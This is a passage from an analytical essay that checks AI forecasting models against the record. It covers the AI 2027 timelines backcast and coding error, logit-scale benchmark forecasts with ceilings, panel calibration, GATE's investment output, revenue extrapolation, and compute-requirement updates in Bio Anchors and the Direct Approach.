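Under this version, v cannot fall below 1, so the past pace stays between 1 and 1.05. The two versions give the same speed at the start and end but differ in between. With a starting speed of 1.1 and a final speed of 8.5, the intended speed at the halfway point is 1.87, while the published code gave 3.06.

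The table shows approximately what each version implies for the dates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 when run backward from April 2025 with Jurkovic's median inputs.

| Version of the model | March 2022 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Superexponential, no research speed-up | 18 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Superexponential, published speed-up | 36 seconds | 12 seconds |
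| Superexponential, corrected speed-up | 18 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Exponential, no research speed-up | 3 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Exponential, published speed-up | 8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Exponential, corrected speed-up | 3 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

The published speed-up causes most of the superexponential curve's mismatch. The curve is too high by a factor of about two without the speed-up and about five with it, and correcting the coding error brings the factor back to about two. The exponential curve falls far too low when run backwards, because a doubling time of 4.5 months is too fast for 2020 to 2024. The coding error happened to offset this by slowing past progress, so the two errors together produced a good fit.

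Lifland's group found the same pattern when it replotted the corrected model. The superexponential backcast looked much better, and the exponential one looked worse for the earliest systems but better for those from 2024 onward. The group admits that the good superexponential fit was partly luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication. They write that they would have found the error if they had run one.

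Both titotal's backcast and the table use median inputs, so they don't show whether a full prior predictive check would also have found the problem. Titotal guessed that METR's data would mostly fall inside the model's 80% range, though only at its edge, and that seems about right. With the other inputs at their medians, the published superexponential curve passes through METR's two early values if the first doubling takes about 2.5 months, the low end of the 80% interval. The one-sided tail area is about 0.11, so an analyst who looked only at horizons might well have accepted the model. Research speed was a much better observable, because a value of 0.2 for 2022 contradicts what the forecasters believed, however wide the other priors are.

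Fitting the faulty model to the early horizons would have made the problem worse, because the fit would have favoured first doublings of around 2.5 months, which give the earliest forecast dates for superhuman coders.

### Replies to the backcast

Another reader commenting on the critique called the backcast of research speed unfair. The factor compares working with AI tools to working by hand. The reader argued that researchers would stop using tools that slowed them down, so the effective factor in 2022 was 1, whatever the equation gives.

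This is a fair account of what researchers would do, but the code had no such floor. The reader's argument supports the corrected equation, which stays above 1, not the published one. The meaning of the factor is also somewhat confused. The code applies it to progress measured in 2024-months, so it should express speed relative to 2024, and values slightly below 1 would be correct for earlier years. Lifland's group later estimated that AI tools were speeding up research by 3% to 8% during 2024. By that measure, research without AI help would run at about 0.95, far above 0.2, and a starting value of 1.1 relative to 2024 was too high.

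After correcting the code, the group asked six people, including Lifland and Jurkovic, to estimate how much successive AI systems had sped up research. The estimates ranged from practically nothing for GPT-3 to about 9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the corrected equation came reasonably close to them. Because two of the six were Lifland and Jurkovic themselves and nobody has measured the true values, the comparison only tests whether the forecasters' beliefs are consistent with each other, a test the published version had failed.

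Lifland also defends going beyond the data more generally. He argues that the evidence on how AI will develop is too thin to settle the important inputs, and that the alternative to a model with intuitive inputs is intuition alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, he said that he gives some weight to fitting the past but feels conflicted about it. He believes horizon growth will become superexponential because of the conceptual arguments, so setting the steepness of the curve from recent data would seem odd to him. His group makes a similar point about backcasts, which rely on a single noisy series that METR assembled from three sets of tasks.

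How convincing this is depends on which claim the backcast tests. A poor fit to systems with horizons of seconds doesn't rule out faster progress at horizons of weeks or months. But the April forecast applied the 10% reduction from the first doubling onward, and it cited METR's faster recent doublings as evidence for this. A forecaster who supports a curve with recent data can't dismiss earlier data when the curve doesn't fit it. By December the group had stopped citing the recent speed-up as support and agreed that it was weak evidence.

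The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted several corrections besides the coding error. Lifland had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported superexponential growth. He withdrew the argument after titotal showed that correcting for this would more likely make recent growth look slower.

The group also agreed that its best-known graph was misleading. The graph showed a curve passing through METR's data and reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its caption described each doubling as 15% easier, although the model used 10%. No simulation had produced this curve, and the code behind it later turned out to contain an error. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had publicly compared new METR results with the curve and said they agreed with the prediction. The group replies that the graph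 had predicted longer horizons for 2025 than a typical simulation did, so a comparison with the real model would have favoured short timelines even more. That may be true, but the published comparison did not test the model.

### What the successor changed

Correcting only the research speed-up made Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder about 9 months later. The May 2025 update had already moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 for other reasons. The largest was that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which added 13 months. With all the corrections, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

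The group released a new model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It keeps the superexponential formula and measures progress in effective compute, which plays the same role as the old model's 2024-months. It mainly differs in modeling the sources of that progress in more detail, including staff, computing power and diminishing returns to research. Lifland now puts about 90% of his probability on superexponential growth, up from 45%, and his median estimate of the reduction per doubling is 8%.

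With median inputs, the old model had reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model reaches it in December 2031, which is 3 to 5 years later. The group breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
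| Updated inputs, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The largest item is in the part of the model that failed titotal's backcast, but the coding error explains only some of that item. The rest comes from diminishing returns to research and a lower estimate of how much AI systems will help before they can do all the coding.

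The new simulations start in 2012, so every run produces a history that anyone can compare with the record. The group also used backcasts of the research speed-up to choose its inputs. This is sensible, but it means that only data from after December 2025 can test the model independently.

### Horizons since publication

METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original model's median inputs give a close match of about 29 minutes for that date, on either the exponential or the superexponential curve, before any research speed-up. However, the implied growth rate depends on the starting date. Lifland's group calculates a doubling time of about 7 months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supports METR's long-run trend, and about 4 months counting from the publication of the forecast five weeks later, which supports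 the faster recent trend.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. Counting from the forecast's publication, the original superexponential curve gives about 80 minutes without the research speed-up and about 130 minutes with the speed-up as published. The recorded horizon doubled about every 5 months, slightly slower than the forecasters' median and well within their interval.

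The successor's inputs come closer. Its forecasters wrote in early December 2025 that their median for the doubling time had risen to between 5.5 and 6 months. Starting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same formula gives a horizon of 59 to 68 minutes with that range and an 8% reduction, compared with about 100 minutes with the original inputs. This is only a rough stand-in for the new model, because it assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate. The new forecast was also much easier to make, because eight more months of results were available than in April.

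The 63-minute figure comes from a different set of tasks than the model's 15-minute starting point. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the original series ends in November 2025 and the current one uses a larger set of tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier results for the new series, partly because testing GPT-3 and other old systems would have required substantial changes to the testing software. A backcast from 2026 to 2020 therefore has to join the two series.

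The choice of success rate matters even more. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that the horizon at an 80% success rate was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February figures were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14. METR later revised the 50% figure to about 12 hours, which still leaves the ratio above 10. If the ratio was 5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon has doubled about every three months since that model, faster than either forecasting model's median. A forecaster could claim that progress was slower or faster than expected, depending on which series she chose.

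Measured time horizons can't yet distinguish the two models, though they should eventually as horizons grow longer. For October 2026, the original superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours without any research speed-up, and the successor's inputs give 3 to 4 hours. These forecasts differ by about a factor of two, while METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13.

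## Benchmark scores and their ceilings

A time horizon can grow without limit, but most benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, report a percentage. A forecasting model that extends a straight line through past scores will eventually produce impossible values. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of difficult academic questions in over 100 subjects. On its text-only questions, the best score rose from 13.4% to 61.4% in about 20 months, or 2.4 percentage points a month. At that pace it would pass 100% after another 16 months. Extended backwards, the line falls below zero about six months before the first score.

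### Simulating scores on the logit scale

The usual remedy is to simulate the logit of the score instead of the score itself:

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. The logit can take any value, and converting it back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) always gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, which takes a score from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

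The simplest forecast is a straight line in logits, x(t) = x₀ + bt, with a slope of b logits a year. The score p then grows at a rate of b × p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. With a slope of 1.4, the rate is 35 percentage points a year at 50% and less than 7 at 5% or 95%.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other results, avoids this by moving such scores slightly inward before converting them. How far they move matters, because 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 logits apart, about as much as scores on HLE rose in 20 months. A forecaster can instead leave the recorded scores unchanged and simulate the number of correct answers, using a binomial distribution as the observation model. In such a simulation, an AI model with a true success rate of 5% solves none of the problems on a 48-problem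 test in about 9% of runs.

### A vague prior on the slope

The logit keeps every simulated score in range, but the simulations can still be implausible. Suppose a forecaster knows little about the slope b and gives it a half-normal prior with a scale of 10 (a bell curve centred on zero, with the negative half removed so that scores never fall). Going from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 logits, so scores rise that far within a year whenever b is above 5.9. This happens in 56% of her simulations, and in 95% if she widens the scale to 100 to be safe.

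A prior that looks noncommittal on the logit scale is a confident prediction that benchmarks will go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in months. Gelman and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with logistic regression.

### Three recorded slopes

Scores on some benchmarks do rise that fast. Besides HLE, the table includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems.

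| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Time between | Logits per year | Time from 5% to 95% at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 months | 6.9 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 48% | 10 months | 3.4 | 21 months |
| HLE, text-only | 13.4% | 61.4% | about 20 months | 1.4 | 4 years |

Intermediate scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 fit the logit line fairly well. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% soon afterwards. Both scores are well below what a straight line in percentage points would give.

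The slope is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI tests models on 48 of the 50 problems, so "about 5%" means two or three correct answers, which would give a slope of 3.7 or 3.1 respectively. Test conditions also changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (units of text) in November 2025 because models kept reaching the old limit. Some of the rise may come from the higher limit.

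Now suppose the forecaster sets a prior that suits HLE, with a median of 1.5 logits a year and a 90% interval from 0.75 to 3. Starting ARC-AGI-2 at 3.0%, the 95th percentile of her simulations after nine months is

x = −3.48 + 3 × 0.75 = −1.23, or a score of about 23%

The recorded score was 84.6%. Under her prior, the probability of a slope of 6.9 or more is about one in 7,000. The result for FrontierMath Tier 4 is better, with a tail area of 0.025, but still poor.

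### How much benchmarks differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer an explanation for these differences. They fit 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the function that turns a logit back into a score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much the difficulty of the tasks varies. If all the tasks are about equally hard, α is large and models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a small gain in capability. A benchmark's slope in logits per year is α times the yearly growth in C. If capability grew equally fast during all three records, α must be about five times as large for ARC-AGI-2 as for HLE.

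This is a reason to draw slopes separately for each benchmark. If a simulation applies a single slope to every benchmark, no draw can reproduce a history in which slopes differ fivefold, however wide the prior is. A better structure is

ln b_j = μ + u + v_j

where μ is the average, u is one draw shared by all benchmarks in a simulation, and v_j is a separate draw for benchmark j. The shared part can be fairly small. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which implies a log standard deviation of only 0.10. They also find that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, so a prior for future years should probably be wider, perhaps 0.3. (Their method for detecting such changes is prone to false alarms, which occurred in 38% of tests on simulated data without any acceleration.)

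The separate part has to be much larger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives scores at the start and end of 2025 for four more benchmarks scored as percentages. They imply slopes of 0.5 logits a year for SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), 0.8 for FrontierMath, and 2.1 for both Cybench (hacking competitions) and OSWorld (simple computer tasks). These four slopes and the three above have a geometric mean of 1.8 and a log standard deviation of 0.88, about twice the forecaster's 0.42. A lognormal prior with these values has a 90% interval of about 0.4 to 7.6 logits a year.

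With this prior, the 95th percentile for ARC-AGI-2 after nine months rises from 23% to 90%, and about 9% of simulated benchmarks go from 5% to 95% within a year. The prior is based partly on ARC-AGI-2, so finding that benchmark's score inside the range isn't a real test. Seven slopes are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the spread would run from about 0.57 to 1.9, which at least excludes 0.42.

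### Which benchmarks get a record

Benchmarks aren't a random sample, because researchers build them to be hard for current models, which favours steep slopes. Suppose designers want the best current model to score below 10%, which requires α(D − C) to exceed 2.2. If the slope α is 10, the tasks only have to be 0.22 units beyond the best model, or about five months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. If α is 2, they have to be 1.1 units beyond it, or about two years of progress. Designers who can write tasks only slightly too hard for current models will therefore mostly end up with steep benchmarks.

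Selection can also make a benchmark's first score too low. If designers discard every question that a current model answers correctly, they discard some that it guessed by luck, and later models will regain those points without being more capable. Benchmarks then get more attention if their scores have risen, so a forecaster looking for examples will find ARC-AGI-2 before she finds a test whose scores stayed flat.

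The starting date can matter just as much. FrontierMath's slope of 0.8 for 2025 starts from the 24% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model in December 2024. Starting from the previous record of 2% gives a slope of 3.5, and starting from the score of about 19% that Epoch AI found in its own tests of o3 gives 1.1.

A forecaster can include selection in the simulation by generating many benchmarks with different values of α and D and keeping only those on which current models score below some cutoff. This is appropriate if she is forecasting scores on next year's new benchmark, because the steep slopes of other new benchmarks are the right comparison. Those slopes are probably too steep for forecasting performance on real work, which nobody selected for being slightly too hard for current models.

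### The ceiling as an input

The ordinary logit assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Errors in the answer key can make that impossible, and on a test with four options per question, guessing alone earns 25%. With a floor c and a ceiling L, the score becomes

p = c + (L − c) / (1 + e^(−x))

Both are inputs, and a forecaster who never mentions L has given it a prior with all its probability on 1.

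According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7. The old set's ceiling was 86% if only the removed problems were impossible to get right, and 62% in the worst case, where all 19 were. The slope over the ten months rises from 3.4 to 3.6 with the first ceiling and to 4.4 with the second. Near the top of the range, the forecast depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Another year at the same pace would bring the score to 97% with no errors, 84% with the first ceiling and 62% with the second.

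A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than the limit on current models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs and found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It guessed that this share would level off below 70% even with unlimited runs. A forecaster who set L to 0.7 would have applied that limit to all future models as well.

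The ceiling mattered even more for RE-Bench, which tests AI models on machine-learning research tasks. Its scale gives the starting code 0 and a human expert's solution 1, so the exact maximum is unknown. In the more complex of their two AI 2027 timelines models, Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5 and fitted a logistic curve to the record. Their prior for the ceiling was normal, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. RE-Bench's designers had estimated a ceiling for each task, and the average was 1.67. The prior puts 91% of its probability above that average and only 2% below 1.5.

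Lifland and Jurkovic reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the saturation date by only about half a year. titotal objected that this tested only ceilings well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve never reaches the threshold at all. The table shows how abruptly this happens, using curves through two scores that Epoch AI gives, 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 at the end of 2025. (The later score covers five of the seven tasks, so the dates are only illustrative.)

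| Assumed ceiling | Date the curve reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | September 2026 |
| 2.0 | October 2026 |
| 1.75 | December 2026 |
| 1.67 | February 2027 |
| 1.55 | September 2027 |
| 1.4 | Never |

Early benchmark scores can't show where the ceiling is, because logistic curves with very different ceilings look alike until growth starts to slow. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the best fit had RE-Bench almost at its maximum already, which titotal didn't believe. A forecaster therefore has to set the ceiling by judgment. It's better to report the share of simulations that never reach the threshold than to choose a range of ceilings that lets all of them reach it.

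The curve had little influence in this case because, as titotal discovered, the code never used it. Lifland and Jurkovic instead entered their own distributions for the saturation date. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Checking the published curve would therefore have tested something the simulations didn't use.

The successor model has a similar input, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. The AI Futures Project models this share as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 1, because a ceiling of exactly 1 would always leave some tasks that humans do better. The reasoning is sensible, but a share can't exceed 1, so anyone simulating the curve should check that the code caps it at 1.

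### Panel forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts from panels also indicate how wide a prior on scores should be. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% intervals.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
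| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On average, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly what 80% intervals should achieve. This is limited evidence of good calibration because the forecasters all predicted the same five outcomes, and a single surprise like Cybench could cause most of them to miss. Most respondents were also early in their careers and expected rapid progress, so other panels may do worse.

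The survey listed a maximum score for each RE-Bench task, and these average 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, so the ceiling may be below 100%. The median forecast of 88% implies a slope of 1.1 logits a year if the ceiling is 100%, but a much bolder 2.4 if it is 90%.

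A statistical forecast for the same date did no better. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated chatbot ratings over time and converted them to scores with a logistic curve. For models with the best available supporting software, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench by January 2026. Both predictions missed in the same direction as the panel's. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73, with a ceiling of 1.67, and expected a score of 1 around December 2026. Their 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the early result fell inside it. They had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

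In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

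The experts' forecast could have raised suspicion before GPT-5.2 appeared. A rise from 14% to 33% in four years is a slope of 0.28 logits a year, lower than any of the seven recorded slopes. A slope that low has a probability of less than 2% under the prior of 0.4 to 7.6.

Noise explains part of the miss, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about 18% of the time. A forecast of a record score on a small test should therefore come from simulating the highest score among several models, not the score of a typical one.

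The median also hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Across the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. A prior based on one typical expert's interval would therefore have a standard deviation about 30% too small to represent the whole panel.

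HLE will soon provide another outcome. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about the best score on the full exam, which stood at 38.3% in early February. At the slope of 1.4 from the text-only questions, the score would reach about 68% by that date. The general prior for the slope, 0.4 to 7.6, gives a 90% range from 47% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be much use for a benchmark that already has its own past scores.

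## Spending levels and milestones that the present contradicts

An analyst can check some outputs of a forecasting model against current facts, without a long series of past records. For example, the model might imply that the world should already be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI, or it might assign some probability to an event having happened by now when it has not.

### The investment GATE calls optimal

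Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a feedback loop in which AI investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, and the resulting economic growth pays for more investment. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), an imaginary social planner divides world output between consumption and investment to maximise the long-run welfare of a typical household. Investment is therefore a result of the model, and its first-year value can be compared with what companies actually spent.

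According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI under the default settings. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model assumes that the world was spending about $200 billion a year on computing power when the simulation starts, so the planner would raise spending roughly a hundredfold at once.

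Real spending has grown quickly, but far less than that. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the total leaves out every other company. Even if the true figure for AI were twice this total, GATE's would still be 30 times higher. If the four companies' spending grew 77% a year, it would reach $25 trillion in about 2032.

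Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's enthusiasm by the size of the prize. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation, so bringing automation forward by even a short time could justify enormous spending. They also tested two reasons why real investors spend less:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. Adding this to the model barely changed investment in 2025.
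- Investors may doubt that AI can automate everything. When the planner also gave a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons, including future regulation, the cost of robots, and conformism among investors. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They are unsure which explanation matters most, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

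They can draw that conclusion because the planner's figure is a recommendation. Real companies compete with one another and have no mandate to maximise a typical household's welfare. To turn the recommendation into a prediction, GATE would need an observation model describing how far real investment falls short of the optimum. Without one, almost any level of real spending is compatible with GATE. The gap therefore doesn't refute GATE, but it's hard to see how it could support GATE's advice either.

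The growth forecasts are weaker. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. That growth depends on the planner's earlier investment, but the four companies' plans for 2026 come to about 0.6% of world output, so the default run already contradicts the record. A user could force investment to match the record until 2026 and let the planner choose afterwards, but the planner would probably make the same jump in investment a year later. Epoch AI itself calls the 20% figure unrealistic and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

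Part of the gap comes from the choice of observable. GATE makes rapid expansion of chip production very expensive. If the existing stock of chips is worth V, then adding chips that would ordinarily cost q in a year costs

V / (χa) × [(1 + aq/V)^χ − 1]

with χ = 4 and a = 2 years by default. Raising spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion, if all of it went on chips, would add new chips only four to six times as fast, depending on whether the starting stock is worth $10 billion or $100 billion. The planner therefore wants a fairly modest increase in chips and is willing to pay an absurd price for it. A check on chip production alone would show a much smaller mismatch than a check on spending.

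Potlogea and Ho worry that adding obstacles until the results look sensible would force the model to give the answer they want. That concern is fair, but GATE's documentation gives ranges for its inputs, so an analyst could draw from those ranges and count how many runs start with investment below, say, 2% of world output. If none do, no choice of inputs within those ranges will help, and the planner is probably the cause. The analyst would first have to rule out numerical errors, because Epoch AI warns that the program that searches for the optimum becomes unreliable for some inputs.

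### Revenue growing 4.1x a year

The AI Futures Project made a much simpler calculation when it released its new model in December 2025. It estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1x annually, and extended the trend to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The idea is that AI that earns most of the world's income can presumably do most of the world's work. The group gives this method some weight but admits it is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

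The arithmetic is correct. Revenue has to grow 5,000-fold, which at 4.1x a year takes log(5,000) / log(4.1) = 6.0 years. The trend passes $45 billion at the end of July 2026 and $58 billion at the end of September.

These revenue figures are less certain than they look. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, gives the starting point for OpenAI. The Business Times (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported more than $40 billion in mid-August. Six weeks later Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported nearly $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. For Anthropic, Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relies on a single source for its end-of-July figure. All of these figures are annualised, which usually means a recent month's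 revenue multiplied by twelve.

Growth from $20 billion to $40 billion by mid-August is an annual rate of about 3x, while growth to $70 billion by late September is 5.3x. The forecast rate of 4.1x lies between them, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI's revenue has grown slower or faster than the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote in December that growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier arrival of advanced AI, and growth of 2x or less for later arrival. If the reports are roughly right, they rule out 2x but don't settle whether growth will reach 4x.

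The starting figure is also ambiguous. If $20 billion was meant to cover the whole industry, it was too low, because OpenAI alone had passed it. Correcting it changes the date little. The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion, which would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 at 4.1x a year, only half a year earlier. The growth rate matters more, since the date is late 2033 at 3x a year and early 2031 at 5.3x.

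So the revenue reported for 2026 doesn't contradict the extrapolation. World output contradicts it later. If the world economy grows 3% a year from $118 trillion in 2025, it will produce about $141 trillion in 2031, and AI revenue of $100 trillion would be 71% of that. Three months later revenue would exceed world output, and by the end of 2032 it would be nearly three times as large. (Revenue can in principle exceed output, because companies pay each other for inputs and each payment counts as revenue. AI could also make the economy grow much faster than 3%.)

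The AI Futures Project would reply that it uses the trend only to estimate when AI dominates the economy, not to forecast revenue after that. This is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing slows the trend before then. Suppose AI revenue follows a logistic curve that levels off at 5% of today's world output, or $5.9 trillion. It would never come close to $100 trillion, yet in September 2026 it would be less than 1% below the exponential trend. As with benchmark scores far below their ceiling, revenue data from 2026 are little help in estimating where the ceiling is. Several more years of 4x growth would raise the minimum plausible ceiling.

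### Requirements that training runs have already met

A forecast can also conflict with the present by assigning probability to an event having already happened when it has not. Any broad distribution for the compute that transformative AI requires is likely to do this, because its lower tail extends below the amount used in past training runs.

In Cotra's Bio Anchors, the hypothesis based on the computation of one human lifetime originally pointed to about 10²⁷ FLOP to train transformative AI, according to a 2022 Epoch AI summary on which she gave detailed feedback. This seemed too low, partly because it implied a substantial probability that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would produce transformative AI. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, plainly wasn't transformative. Cotra settled on a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%. She also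 raised the requirement for the hypothesis based on the human genome, partly because nobody had built transformative AI yet.

In both cases she moved the distribution upwards, treating the failure of the lowest values as evidence against the values just above them. This seems right, since a hypothesis that is wrong about AlphaStar is probably also wrong about a training run twice that size. However, no rule determines how far to move the distribution.

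Anyone who repeats this exercise today has to adjust training compute for algorithmic progress, because Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI gives the largest training run at the start of 2025 as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With five years of progress at Epoch AI's later estimate of 3x a year, that run is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the median of the lifetime hypothesis. At the 1.3x a year that Cotra assumed, it is equivalent to only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

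On the faster estimate, the evidence has eliminated about half of the lifetime hypothesis's probability. If the other hypotheses lose almost nothing, rescaling the whole mixture reduces the lifetime hypothesis's weight from 5% to about 2.6%. Cutting and rescaling each hypothesis separately would leave that weight at 5%, so the eliminated half would not count against the hypothesis.

GATE has the opposite problem, because it excludes low compute requirements that nothing observed so far gives reason to exclude. Its default requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, based on Cotra's distribution, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The bottom of that range is above the medians of two of Cotra's hypotheses, to which she gave a combined weight of 20%. No training run has come anywhere near 10³³ FLOP, even in effective compute.

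### The early years of the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) is based on a scaling law instead of the brain. The scaling law is a fitted relationship between the compute used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. The Direct Approach uses it to estimate how much compute an AI system would need before readers could no longer easily tell its scientific papers from those of human scientists. Epoch AI polled its own staff for two important inputs: how much text a reader would need to see, and how much slower human judges are than ideal ones at telling the papers apart.

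Epoch AI's results page gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 explanation of the model, also gives 10% by 2025 but has a median of 2033. Epoch AI changed the inputs several times, and its page describes them inconsistently. The main text says that spending on training grows by 146% to 246% a year, while the technical specification still uses an older distribution centred on 63%. Running the code is therefore a more reliable way to check the early years than reading the description.

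The 10% is more notable because Epoch AI had already adjusted the requirement to account for transformative AI not having arrived. It treated arrival as a random event that becomes more frequent as training runs grow. If R is the amount of compute at which arrival would take one year on average, the probability of seeing nothing so far is

exp[ −Σ tᵢ (Cᵢ / R)^0.3 ]

where each Cᵢ is a size of training run and tᵢ is the number of years at that size. Epoch AI used eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. Multiplying the prior by this probability leaves a requirement of 10²⁴ with 5% of its original weight, 10²⁵ with 22%, 10²⁶ with 46% and 10²⁸ with 82%, before everything is rescaled to add up to 1.

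This is gentler than deleting every value below 10²⁵, and it allows for the possibility that a training run was large enough but failed for some other reason. The exponent of 0.3 also penalises requirements that no training run had met, although Epoch AI says it only determines how smooth the update is. A requirement of 10²⁶ keeps 46% of its weight, whereas it would keep 90% with an exponent of 1.

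Another adjustment has the opposite effect. Epoch AI considers its method's estimates upper bounds, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists' papers, so it multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ by 5/7 on the logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10³², for example, becomes 10³⁰. This puts more probability just above the size of the 2023 runs, which raises the chance of arrival in the first few years.

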